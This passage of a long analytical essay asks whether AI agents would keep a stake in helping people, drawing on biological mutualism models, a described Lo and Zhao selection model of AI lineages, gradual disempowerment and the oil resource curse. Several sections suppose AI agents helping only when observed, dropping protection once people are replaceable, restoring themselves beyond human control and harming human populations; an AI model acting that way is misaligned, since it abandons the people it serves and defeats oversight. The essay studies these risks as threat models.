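which never exceeds about 1.65E. After ten generations, the error is 10E in the first case and at most 1.55E in the second. AI companies have no reason to delete their old text, so model collapse gives people little protection.

Since then, AI companies have relied more on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained on mathematics and programming problems without any worked solutions. The model tried many approaches, and a program rewarded the ones that reached the right answer. Its score on a hard American mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%. Later that year, in *Absolute Zero*, Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model set its own programming problems and check its answers by running the code. The model outperformed similar ones that had learned from tens of thousands of examples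 chosen by people. Both projects started with models already trained on a great deal of human text, but neither needed people to produce more.

Computers can't check answers so easily in most professions, so AI companies pay experts to demonstrate their work or grade a model's attempts. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals for this purpose, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Assadi's employer, Mechanize, sells leading AI companies simulated settings where their models can practise. This spending shows that AI companies still need skilled people.

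An expert who writes down how to judge an answer may be needed less afterwards. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. An AI model could then apply those criteria repeatedly. The doctors would have to return for new treatments and new kinds of mistake, but not to grade every answer. Spending on experts can therefore rise for years as companies move from one profession to the next, even though they need each profession less once its experts have written the criteria.

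Some things can't be learned from existing text or from practice inside a computer. Assadi points out that one can discover new facts about chess while sitting in a room, but not about geography. An AI that wants to make better chips has to make some and test them. AI will keep needing this feedback from the world, since a more capable AI would have more to find out. The feedback doesn't have to come through people, though. They run most of the laboratories and factories that supply it now, but robots and sensors could gradually take over the work.

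The only thing AI agents must get from people is information about people, such as which explanation they find clear or whether a drug cures them. DeepSeek encountered this need on a small scale. The reasoning of its model R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed several languages, so the company added thousands of readable examples when it trained a second model, R1. An AI will want this kind of data for as long as it sells to people or cares about them, and would otherwise have no use for it.

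## Why do some partnerships last after their first benefit has faded?

If people one day have little to sell to AI agents, the agents might still have a reason to help them, because what happens to one side also affects the other. Biologists call one version of this partner fidelity feedback, which Joel Sachs and colleagues described in a 2004 review of how cooperation evolves. Two individuals stay together for so many exchanges that how each treats the other eventually affects its own welfare. Helping a partner makes it stronger and so able to give more in return. Neither side has to keep track of favors, choose its partners or punish anyone.

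Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, are a standard example. They descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, and in most animals they pass from mother to offspring. Shou (2015) explains in *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* that a mitochondrion that does less for its host and copies itself faster can spread within a cell. But it then weakens the animal it lives in, and it cannot move to a healthier one.

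Feedback can help a partnership outlast its first benefit if the partners have since become useful to each other in other ways, or if replacing a partner has become difficult. It doesn't keep a partnership going after all the benefits have stopped.

### Feedback, choice and punishment

Sachs and colleagues contrasted feedback with partner choice. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, but some cheat by biting off healthy tissue. The larger fish prefer cleaners that have treated them or other fish well, so a cheat loses clients even if the fish it bites stay healthy.

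Sanctions punish a partner already in place. Soybean plants house bacteria in root lumps called nodules, where the bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues surrounded some nodules with a gas mixture that contained almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria had almost none to convert. The plants seem to have cut the oxygen supply to those nodules, and the bacteria inside reproduced only about half as much as those in other nodules.

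A plant's response to useless bacteria may not be punishment. In *Are Mutualisms Maintained by Host Sanctions or Partner Fidelity Feedback?* (2010), Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues used the economics of employment contracts to distinguish punishment from partner fidelity feedback. An employer can pay to monitor and discipline a lazy worker, which is like punishment. Under feedback, the worker is more like a shareholder in the company, who loses money when it does badly even if nobody disciplines him. They found that costly punishment was unlikely to evolve from scratch, and that published data on soybeans and their relatives fitted feedback better. On this view, a plant responds to useless bacteria as it would to any other setback, "such as infertile soil" (Harvard Gazette, *I'll get mine, Jack*, 2010).

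Weyl and colleagues said the same of yuccas, desert plants that depend on moths for pollination. The moths lay eggs in the flowers, and their larvae eat some of the seeds. If a moth lays too many eggs, the yucca often drops the flower, and the larvae die. Yuccas also drop flowers that experimenters have damaged, so this may be an ordinary response to damage rather than punishment. Shou replies that a plant could still have evolved to detect cheats and use that response against them. Shou thinks both camps are right, but at different levels. There is feedback within each flower, because the larvae share its fate, and choice at the level of the whole plant, which keeps some groups of larvae and drops others.

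The distinction matters for people because punishment requires the ability to spot bad behaviour and respond to it. People might lose that ability if AI agents became far more capable than them. Feedback could protect even a partner that can't detect cheating, as long as harming that partner also hurts the cheat.

Partner choice can also undermine itself. Foster and Kokko (2006), in *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms*, simulated hosts that could favour the more helpful of the organisms living on or inside them, at a small disadvantage to themselves. The choosy hosts did well at first and weeded out the unhelpful partners. Once nearly all the partners were helpful, choosing had the same disadvantage but no further benefit, so the hosts stopped choosing and cooperation collapsed. Cooperation lasted only if enough newcomers of mixed quality kept arriving. One in 100 partners each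 generation was enough, but one in 100,000 was too few. A company that stopped checking its AI agents because they had all behaved well would run a similar risk.

### How long must a partnership last for helping to pay?

Suppose helping costs 1 now and makes the partner bigger by 1. This extra size produces growth of 20% a round. Half of the growth goes back to the helper and the partner keeps the rest, so the extra size increases by 10% a round. The helper gets 0.1 in the first round, 0.11 in the second, and so on. After n rounds it has received

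0.1 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + ... + 1.1^(n-1)) = 1.1^n - 1.

That comes to 0.95 after seven rounds and 1.14 after eight, so helping pays only if the partnership lasts at least eight rounds.

In 2006 Kevin Foster and Tom Wenseleers published a general model of mutualism, meaning cooperation between species that benefits both. They found that a large benefit relative to the cost, high relatedness within each species, and high fidelity between the species favour it. As Foster and Kokko explain, enough of the benefit has to return to the individual that helped, or to its relatives, before the partners separate.

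In the example, a helper that shares the return equally with nine unrelated others that don't help needs 26 rounds to break even, instead of eight. If the partnership has a 10% chance of ending before each return arrives, a lone helper needs 12 rounds to expect to break even. At 20%, the expected return never exceeds 0.67, so the helper can't expect to break even however long the partnership might last.

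The calculation also assumes that the helper has no better use for what it gives away. If it could keep the 1 and grow by 20% a round itself, it would do better not to help. Feedback works best when each side has plenty of something that the other lacks.

### A plant and a fungus that cannot leave each other

For more than 400 million years, plants have given carbon to the fungi in their roots and received phosphorus and other minerals in return. Many biologists think such trade needs partner choice or something similar to limit cheating. Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, using a model with no choice or punishment.

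In each of ten steps, the plant gathers an amount of carbon equal to its size, and the fungus does the same with phosphorus. Each also gathers a smaller amount of the other resource, depending on how self-sufficient it is. They trade, and then each grows by the amount of whichever resource it has less of. Their final sizes determine how well they reproduce. Over up to 2,000 generations, the share each gives away evolves and can become negative, meaning that it takes from its partner.

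Suppose each side can gather only 10% of the other resource for itself. Without trade, both grow by 10% a step and are 2.6 times as large after ten steps. If each gives away 45% of what it gathers best, both grow by 55% a step and are 80 times as large after ten steps.

If the fungus keeps all its phosphorus while the plant still gives 45% of its carbon, the fungus gains nothing in the first step. Its growth depends on carbon, and it already has more phosphorus than it needs. From the second step on it does worse, because a plant short of phosphorus stays small and has less carbon to give. The fungus grows to 13 times its starting size instead of 80 times. Cheating doesn't benefit the fungus, so the plant doesn't need to detect or punish it.

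Grasso and colleagues tried 231 combinations of self-sufficiency levels, and stable trade that benefited both sides evolved in 66% of them. A stable form of trade always existed when both sides could gather no more than 75% of the other resource for themselves, but never when either could gather 95% or more. In my example, the gain almost disappears when both can gather 95%, as trade would make them only about 14% larger after ten steps.

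In some runs of the model, however, each side took resources it did not need, because a weaker partner could do less harm to it. Both sides then evolved to take more and more until one or both died out. Whether a run ended in trade or extinction depended partly on its starting conditions.

The result depends on strong assumptions. In the model, each plant has one fungus for life, and neither can leave, even if the other harms it. Real plants and fungi often have several partners at once, and Grasso and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the trade less stable. They also fix how self-sufficient each side is, so neither can respond to a bad partner by becoming more self-sufficient. Real plants do seem to rely less on fungi in soil rich in phosphorus, where the partnership is often weaker. But fungi also help protect plants from disease, so a plant could still benefit from keeping its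 fungus when it has enough phosphorus.

### Why a replaceable partner is not worth protecting

*Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) looks at partners who can leave. It starts from the idea that one party can have a stake in another's survival without expecting any thanks. An animal that rests in a tree's shade gains from keeping the tree alive, even though the tree can't know it was helped.

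In the model, two partners trade favours. Each favour is worth b to the one who receives it and costs c to the one who gives it, so each partner gains b - c a round. The chance of another round is w, and the partnership lasts 1/(1 - w) rounds on average. One partner may be about to die, go bankrupt or become unable to cooperate for some other reason. The other can pay a to raise its chance of staying available by Δw. If it fails anyway, the helper has a chance f of finding an equally good replacement. When nobody can see the help, it pays if

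(1 - f) × Δw × (b - c)/(1 - w) > a.

Suppose each partner gains 10 a round and the chance of another round is 50%, so the partnership is worth 20. Helping raises the partner's chance of staying available from 50% to 60%. The table shows the most it would be worth giving up to help, assuming that anyone who sees a refusal stops cooperating for good.

| | No replacement | 80% chance of a replacement |
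|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the help | 2 | 0.4 |
| The partner and the possible replacement see it | 12 | 18.4 |

When a partner is easy to replace, helping them secretly is much less worthwhile because losing them matters less, but visible help becomes more worthwhile because the possible replacement is watching. Barclay warns that this can produce superficial cooperation, in which partners help while others are looking and leave when someone is in real trouble.

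In this example, though, easy replacement encourages visible help only if the chance that observers hold a refusal against the helper is above 20%. If that chance were only 10%, easy replacement would cut the value of visible help from 3 to 2.2.

The model assumes that there is only one possible replacement, that all cooperative partners are equally valuable, and that each side cooperates only as long as the other does. Barclay reports that relaxing several of these assumptions does not change the main result. Experiments by Pleasant and Barclay also provide some support. People were less willing to save a cooperative partner when a good alternative was available, and more willing to pay to keep a partner in the game than to increase the partner's earnings.

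In 1996, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described a related problem they called the banker's paradox. Banks prefer to lend to people who are likely to repay, but those who most need a loan are the worst credit risks. Likewise, people most need help when they are badly ill or injured, which is when they are least able to return it. Tooby and Cosmides suggested that people evolved to deal with this by becoming irreplaceable to a few others, who would then lose something important if their partner died.

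People would face the banker's paradox if AI took over most work. They would need more from AI agents just as they had less to give in return, and an agent that could easily replace them would have little reason to help.

### Would AI agents and people be partners of this kind?

Feedback requires a long association, shared fortunes and a partner that is hard to replace. AI agents differ from mitochondria and fungi in all three ways.

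An AI agent may work on a task for only a few hours, and AI companies often replace their leading models within a year. If each round in the earlier example took a year, a model that helped people would be out of use long before the eight years needed to break even. An AI lineage, a family of copies and successors that share weights or training, could last long enough. Copies of the same model are as alike as clones, so a benefit to one might count as a benefit to all. But developers can change a model's goals between versions, so the successor that received the return might not share the original's goals.

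Companies already provide faster feedback by retraining models that users dislike and dropping models that don't sell. But this is mostly partner choice by people, and it rewards whatever users and companies can see. It would also lose its effect if people no longer decided which models to train and run.

It is harder to say whether AI agents and people share the same fortunes. A mitochondrion can't leave its cell, but a model is a file that someone, or perhaps the model itself, can copy to another data centre, so an agent could survive the failure of any one customer or company. For now, AI systems as a group can't do without humanity, because they all rely on power stations and chip factories that people run. Shou's point about levels applies here, because the tie between all AI systems and all people could be strong even if the tie between any one agent and any one person is weak.

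Even if AI lineages as a group are strongly tied to humans, that may not be enough to change what each lineage does. If one lineage used its resources to keep power workers healthy, its rivals would get the electricity too. With ten rival lineages sharing the benefit equally, the one that helped the workers would need 26 rounds to recover the resources it used, as in the earlier example, and each would prefer to let another do it. A single dominant lineage would get the whole benefit, so it would have more reason to look after the workers it needed.

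People will probably become easier to replace as robots improve. Even strong dependence can end in nature. Aphids can hardly reproduce without the bacteria in their cells, yet some related insects have replaced bacteria they once relied on. In Barclay's model, the value of secret help falls steadily as a replacement becomes easier to find. If robots had a 90% chance of being able to take over a worker's job, protecting that worker would be worth only a tenth as much to an AI agent as if no robot could do it. Under the switching rule, by contrast, an agent stays until the alternative is good enough and then leaves all at once. An agent could therefore stop protecting people well before it stopped working with them.

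This change might be hard to see. While AI agents still wanted people as customers or employers, having more people to choose from could make the agents more helpful in public, even as they lost their reason to protect any particular person. Once their best alternatives were robots or other AIs, the agents would have a reason to help people publicly only if those other AIs cared how the agents treated people. Good conduct that people can observe is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a stake in their survival. Help that an agent gave when it had no reason to think anyone would find out would be better evidence.

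## Does depending on humans give AI systems a reason to benefit them?

If ten rival AI lineages all depend on the same power workers, each does better if another does the work of keeping those workers healthy. Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model of this problem and found one way around it. In their model, lineages that leave more copies become more common, and the AI systems don't think about human welfare or decide to be kind. The question is therefore whether a lineage that helps people can outgrow one that doesn't.

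AI systems that depend on humans can have a reason to help people as insurance, if the whole lineage of systems sometimes breaks down at once and people then choose to rescue the systems that have helped them.

### How the insurance works

Lo and Zhao divide AI computing power into equal units called instances, each big enough to run one copy of a standard model. The instances in a lineage follow the same inherited policy. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

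In a normal generation, an instance earns resources, such as revenue, that pay for new instances. It can spend them all on copying itself, or spend a fraction c on something useful to people, such as public-health work.

Each generation also has a probability p of a shock that hits every instance at once. The shock could come from a fault in their shared weights, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Companies do run many copies of a model together. Lo and Zhao give the example of about 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

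After a shock, an instance survives only if people or its own lineage can restore it. People restore helpful instances with probability s and unhelpful ones with probability 1 - s. They make no mistakes when s is 1 and choose at random when s is 1/2.

In this example, shocks come once in 50 generations on average (p = 0.02), helping uses a tenth of an instance's resources (c = 0.10), people never make mistakes, and lineages can't restore themselves. The table follows five lineages through 49 normal generations and then a shock. Sizes are percentages of the size that the never-helping lineage reaches just before the shock.

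| Share of instances that help people | Size before the shock | Size after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 61% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 37% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| All | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The lineage that never helps is far ahead until the shock wipes it out. The lineage that always helps loses nothing in the shock, but by then it is too far behind for that to matter. The lineage in which a fifth of the instances help ends up largest.

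This works only because people favour the instances that helped them. If they restored all instances equally, selection would favour giving no help, however much AI depended on people. A benefit that all lineages share, such as healthier power workers, can't give the lineage that spent resources on it an advantage over its rivals.

### How much help does selection favour?

When people offer rescue but no other reward, the share of helpful instances that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

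f* = p/c - (1 - p)(1 - s)/r - (1 - p)(hA/hH)/r, where r = 2s - 1.

The share is 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. Human restoration capacity, hH, is the number of instances that survive a shock for each one that people restore. The lineage's own capacity, hA, is the number that survive per instance without human help. The variable r is a helpful instance's chance of human rescue minus an unhelpful one's.

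The first term, p/c, is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are frequent and helping takes few resources. The other two terms are subtracted from it. The second accounts for unhelpful instances that people rescue by mistake, and the third for autonomous restoration, the lineage's ability to recover without people.

With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and s = 1, the second term disappears and the formula becomes

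f* = 0.20 - 0.98 × hA/hH.

A lineage that can't restore itself does best when 20% of its instances help people. If it can do a tenth as much for itself as people can do for it, the best share falls to about 10%. The best share is zero once that ratio reaches about 0.204, so selection stops favouring help while people can still do almost five times as much for the lineage as it can do for itself.

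Human mistakes also reduce the share quickly. If the lineage can't restore itself and people correctly judge which systems have benefited them 95% of the time, the share is about 15%. It falls to about 8% at 90% accuracy and to zero at 85%. People might struggle to be this accurate, especially if the systems were more capable than humans.

People would also have to use that judgement to decide which systems to rescue, and they probably do not do so now. After an outage, a company restarts the service its customers pay for. This favours AI systems that benefit people only to the extent that profitable systems are also good for the public.

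Rewards in normal times can encourage helping much more than rescue during shocks can. Suppose people give extra resources, worth a fraction B of an instance's normal earnings, to the instances they judge helpful. If r × B is at least c, the cost of helping, the reward covers that cost and selection favours a lineage in which every instance helps. If people judge with 95% accuracy, a reward of just over 11% of normal earnings would cover a cost of 10%, even if shocks were very rare.

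This makes steady payment look more promising than the threat of withholding repairs. But people must still have enough of something that AI lineages can use. If there were ten times as many AI systems, each earning as much as before, a reward worth 11% of their earnings would cost people ten times as much.

### When AI lineages can restore themselves

So far, a lineage's ability to restore itself has been fixed. Lo and Zhao also let lineages use resources to increase it, and each unit of resources adds ζ (zeta) units of autonomous restoration. A unit used to help people instead provides r × hH/c units of human restoration. This equals 10 units if hH is 1, people make no mistakes (r = 1) and helping takes a tenth of an instance's resources (c = 0.1).

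If investing in self-repair yields 9.9 units, selection favours a lineage that gives up 2% of its normal resources so that 20% of its instances can help people, and that puts nothing into self-repair. At 10.1 units, it favours a lineage that puts that 2% into self-repair and gives no help. A 2% improvement in repair technology therefore ends the help as abruptly as under the switching rule.

The switch is sharp because the two kinds of restoration are perfect substitutes in the model. In practice, a lineage might learn to restart its own software long before it could replace a burnt-out transformer, so it could need both kinds for some time. Help would then probably decline in stages. People could speed up this decline if they used their control of repairs to demand better terms, because that would make self-repair more attractive.

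Selection can also stop favouring help without any improvement in technology. Suppose people can do only a fixed amount of restoration after each shock, so each AI instance gets less as the number of instances grows. If a lineage can initially do 5% as much for itself as people can do for it, selection favours a population in which about 15% of instances are helpful. That share falls to 10% when the number of instances doubles, to 0.4% when it doubles again, and to zero with a little more growth.

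The loss is permanent if AI lineages could keep growing on average without human help. If they couldn't, shocks would keep reducing their numbers, and selection might favour helping people again whenever more restoration was available.

Whether dilution matters depends on the kind of repair. A technician can replace only so many parts in a day, but one software patch can fix every copy of a model. Lo and Zhao assume that repair is scarce when they study dilution, but that it serves every copy when they study how the two populations grow together. Having more AI systems would therefore weaken the tie mainly where people do physical repairs.

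### People might stop checking

Finding out which AI systems have been helpful takes effort. Lo and Zhao imagine two kinds of people, those who check before restoring a system and those who restore systems at random. They assume that children inherit their parents' habit. If helpful AI benefits everyone equally, people who don't check get the same benefit without the effort, so they leave more descendants and checking eventually dies out.

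In the running example, with no autonomous restoration, selection favours some help only if more than 71% of people check, even if those who check are never wrong. Checking can survive if it gives the people who check a large enough extra benefit, but only if enough people check from the start. When too few people check, AI lineages don't help, so checking brings no benefit.

This is the least convincing part of the model. A government can tax everyone and hire inspectors, as governments do for food and aircraft, so people don't have to wait for better habits to spread by inheritance. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. The free-rider problem seems more realistic between countries. A country that refused to restart profitable but harmful AI systems would bear the whole cost, while its neighbours would get part of the benefit.

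People might also lose the ability to manage without AI. In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao suppose that keeping this ability puts people at a disadvantage in normal times but saves them when AI systems fail. Under selection, the share of people who keep it equals the chance of a failure in a human generation divided by the size of the disadvantage. If the disadvantage is 30% and the chance of failure is 10%, a third of people keep the ability. If AI becomes more reliable and the chance falls to 1%, about 3% do.

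### Can AI wipe out the people it depends on?

Selection may favour some help, but not enough for people to survive. In the model, helpful AI instances make the human population grow faster and unhelpful ones slow its growth. Both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people.

If an unhelpful instance does as much harm as a helpful one does good, and AI's influence can grow without limit, people are safe in the long run only if more than half of all instances are helpful. A share of 20% would be enough only if an unhelpful instance did less than a quarter as much harm as a helpful one did good. If the helpful share is too low and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population falls towards zero.

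The result is different if AI systems can't restore themselves at all without people. As human numbers fall, people can restore less, so each shock does more damage to the AI population. With fewer AI systems, people suffer less harm. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, an AI population like this can't drive human numbers to zero. In one simulation, 20% of AI instances were helpful, but people needed 32%. Human numbers fell, the AI population collapsed, people recovered, and AI began to grow again.

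This protection is limited. The proof doesn't rule out a terrible decline before the recovery, and the simulated populations can shrink indefinitely without reaching zero, whereas a real population of a few hundred people might die out. Harm in the model builds up gradually, so it doesn't cover a sudden attack by an AI that hadn't realised how much it needed people. It also doesn't cover an AI that could force people to work, because people in the model freely choose which systems to restore.

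If AI has some ability to restore itself, the outcome can depend on luck. In another set of simulations, shocks hit a tenth of generations, helping used up a fifth of an instance's resources, and people were right 98% of the time. A larger human population could provide more restoration. People again needed 32% of instances to be helpful. Here, selection favours that much help only when people can do nearly six times as much for a lineage as it can do for itself.

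The human population therefore had to grow large enough before the AI population grew too harmful. Lo and Zhao ran the simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point, changing only the random shocks, and people succeeded in 52% of the runs. Early shocks to AI helped people by slowing it down. In one run where people succeeded, AI suffered five shocks in the first human generation, compared with only one in a run where they failed.

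The 52% depends on numbers Lo and Zhao chose for illustration, so it is not a forecast. It does show how two worlds with the same technology and the same human policies could end up very differently. In the runs that people lost, the decline reinforced itself because a smaller population could restore less, which gave AI lineages even less reason to help.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

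The insurance works by spreading risk, so it needs some instances of a lineage to help people while others don't. If all the instances act alike, the lineage can't spread its risk this way, and selection favours either complete help or none.

In the running example, when instances act independently, selection favours some help until a lineage can do about 20% as much for itself as people can do for it, but when they all act together, help disappears once that figure passes about 0.6%. Even if the lineage can't restore itself at all, people must be right more than 99.4% of the time for help to persist when instances act together, compared with about 86% when they act independently.

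The truth is probably between the two versions. Copies of the same model often behave alike in similar situations, which makes the harsher version hard to dismiss. But they work for different users on different tasks, so the same policy could lead some copies to help people and others not to.

Nobody knows the right values for the model's parameters either. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations, all without rewards or autonomous restoration. Selection favoured some help in 7.9% of them and enough help for human survival in only 2.4%. These figures aren't probabilities, because the parameter ranges are guesses. When they assumed more frequent shocks, more accurate people, help that took less to provide and a lower requirement for survival, the share with enough help for human survival rose from 2.4% to 99.7%.

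Two changes to the set-up are more informative because they correspond to things people or AI lineages could do. Adding rewards worth 20% of an instance's normal earnings raised the 2.4% figure to 36.4%. But when lineages could do a tenth as much for themselves as people could do for them, selection favoured no help at all in 95% of the combinations.

Selection may also be too slow to matter. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens when people first use penalties and rewards to make AI helpful and then stop. With 50 AI generations to each human generation, the AI population typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, to get close to its long-run level of help. Companies can change how they train a model within months, so their decisions would matter far more than selection as long as they remained in charge.

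Help can disappear much faster if people don't distinguish between lineages at all. When helping takes 5% of an instance's resources and shocks are rare, a lineage that always helps shrinks, relative to one that never helps, to about 8% of its initial size within a single human generation.

The result about shared benefits depends much less on these assumptions. It holds for any frequency of shocks and any cost of helping, whether or not instances act independently. The sudden switch, the dilution of human help and the 52% figure all depend on particular assumptions about repairs, and the 52% figure also depends on the starting numbers.

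### Do states serve people because they need them?

People already live under powerful institutions that depend on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence is a large part of why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct influence, but states also need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than elections.

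The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them. A state that wanted skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that wanted motivated soldiers had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

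AI could remove these reasons without anyone planning it. A government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages, and use AI systems in place of many officials, police officers and soldiers. Governments that held back from these changes might fall behind rival states. Elections could continue, but a government that ignored their results would have less to fear from strikes, tax revolts or a mutinous army.

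Kulveit and colleagues warn that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, could make matters worse. People would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They would have enough to live on, but little power to object if the payments stopped.

States have a better reason to look after people than the AI lineages in Lo and Zhao's model do. A country that educates its children keeps most of the benefit, because most of them will work and pay taxes there. Rival AI lineages all rely on the same engineers and power workers, so a lineage that helps these workers also benefits its rivals. People can also withhold taxes or obedience from one government, which is much like restoring only the AI systems that have helped them.

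*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises stories of gradual disempowerment and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is open to question while AI still relies on human economies and governments. If those institutions deteriorated badly, they might be unable to supply the chips and power needed for further progress. This would be less of a problem for AI as it approached self-sufficiency.

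### Governments that live on oil

Oil-rich states provide a partial test of whether governments serve their people because they need them. In a rentier state, the government gets much of its income from abroad, usually by selling oil, so it has less need to tax its people. The economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, observed that such a government could pay off pressure groups and suppress its opponents without asking taxpayers for money. Later writers used the phrase "no representation without taxation" for the idea that a government with less need to tax its people is also less accountable to them.

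A good deal of evidence supports this. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) concludes that oil has helped authoritarian governments survive, at least since the 1970s. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Ross also reports that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960.

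If oil keeps authoritarian governments in power, falling oil production should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 had become more democratic. Part of that change might have happened anyway, but after 15 years the countries' democracy scores were about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than the general trend among oil producers would imply.

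The timing fits the theory too. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10% of GDP after ten years, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Democracy scores rose by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980, when more governments controlled their own oil income, and by about 20 points in the largest producers among them, though there were only six of those. Even after their peaks, oil producers remained much less democratic than other countries.

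Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that oil has such a general effect. They argue that any curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think the small Gulf states distort the comparison through survivorship bias, which arises when a study includes only cases that lasted. Once they correct for it, they find no evidence of a curse. They also point out that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies despite their oil, and that oil money arguably helped pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

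Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, describe a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo that followed changes within countries over time and found no clear link between oil and democracy. Some sceptics suspect that bad governments pump more oil. Ross replies that companies avoid unstable and undemocratic countries, so those countries tend to find and produce less oil than they otherwise would. If he is right, comparisons between countries would understate the resource curse.

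Brazil provides a cleaner test because local politicians can't influence the fixed formula that distributes offshore oil royalties, and the wells are too far away to affect the local economy in other ways. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, compared about 950 municipalities that receive these royalties. Oil money helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where institutions were weak. In those places, incumbents used it to hire more public employees and spent more on their campaigns.

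This fits Norway, which already had a capable civil service and strong institutions when it found oil. Guyana, which discovered an enormous amount of oil more recently, may be another exception. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that oil has not fundamentally changed Guyana's politics in the way the theory predicts.

On balance, the evidence suggests that money from outside strengthens whoever is already in power when courts, legislatures and auditors are too weak to stop them. It doesn't show that governments abandon their people whenever they don't need tax revenue. If the same holds for AI, people would be safer in countries that had strong institutions before the money arrived.

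But oil states test only part of the argument, because an oil-rich ruler may not need taxpayers but still needs soldiers, police officers and officials. Many such rulers also keep taxes low and spend generously on the public, partly to prevent unrest, so their subjects can live comfortably with little political power. A government with AI soldiers and officials would have less reason to fear unrest, so oil states may understate the danger.

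Oil reserves also run down, and when production falls, a government may have to rely on taxes again, as many of the countries that Andersen and colleagues studied seem to have done. Income from AI has no similar natural limit, and a government that had lived on it for decades might never need its people's taxes again.

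## Can dependence between partners become irreversible?

Over millions of years, many insects and the bacteria inside them have lost the ability to live apart. They can't reverse this, whereas a state that relies on oil revenue can go back to taxing its people when the oil runs down. If AI agents and people also lost the ability to function without each other, they could remain dependent on each other long after people had stopped offering anything new.

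### How aphids became addicted to a bacterium

Aphids live on plant sap, which contains very little of some amino acids that animals need but can't make. About 150 million years ago, an ancestor of today's aphids acquired *Buchnera*, a bacterium that makes these amino acids. Almost all of the roughly 5,000 aphid species still carry it in special cells, and mothers pass it to their young. *Heritable symbiosis* (Bennett and Moran, 2015) describes what has happened to the two partners since.

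Aphids now need *Buchnera* for more than its original benefit, which was to supply amino acids missing from their food. Females that have lost the bacterium because of antibiotics, heat or old age produce few or no young, even when their diet is adequate.

This happened because *Buchnera* was always there. A mutation that made an aphid's development rely on the bacterium did harm only when the bacterium was absent, so the mutation could spread. Bennett and Moran describe such hosts as addicted, and point out that a host can become addicted even to a harmful microbe if it never has to live without it. In an interview with Inverse, the biologist Tobin Hammer compares this to needing caffeine. Hammer functions badly without it, but few people would count that as a benefit of caffeine.

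### Why the bacterium decays

*Buchnera* is trapped too, for a different reason. Free-living bacteria exist in enormous numbers, and many can pick up useful genes from their surroundings. *Buchnera* lives in much smaller populations, sealed inside aphids. It is also clonal, meaning each bacterium is a copy of its parent, apart from new mutations, and never exchanges genes with others.

In a small population, harmful mutations can spread by chance. Suppose there are K bacteria and a mutation reduces reproduction by a fraction s. According to a standard formula that Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, use in their model, the chance that the mutation eventually takes over is

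(e^(2s) - 1)/(e^(2Ks) - 1).

In a population of size K, a mutation with no effect takes over with probability 1/K. A mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1% takes over about 90% as often as that in a population of 100, 31% as often in a population of 1,000, and almost never in a population of 10,000.

Clonal bacteria have no good way to get rid of these mutations. If the healthiest ones carry three harmful mutations each and happen to leave no descendants, the healthiest that remain carry four. If bacteria with different mutations could exchange genes, some of their descendants would have fewer harmful mutations than either parent. Without that exchange, the lowest number of harmful mutations in the population rises each time the healthiest line dies out, and it rarely falls. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller.

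Mutations also break genes outright, and later mutations delete what is left. This happens most easily to genes that the host can do without for a while. Some aphids live in galls, swellings on plants where the sap is probably richer, and their *Buchnera* have lost the ability to make certain nutrients. These aphids must now get those nutrients from their food, so they may never be able to return to poorer plants.

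Since an aphid can't survive without *Buchnera*, selection favours aphids that make up for the bacterium's faults. The same is true of other sap-feeding insects. In mealybugs and psyllids, the bacteria have lost most of the genes for building their own outer envelope, and the insects' genomes now contain genes for building it. This help lets the bacteria survive further losses, which the insects then have to make up for as well. Bennett and Moran call this process an evolutionary "rabbit hole", and it has left some bacteria with fewer than 150 genes.

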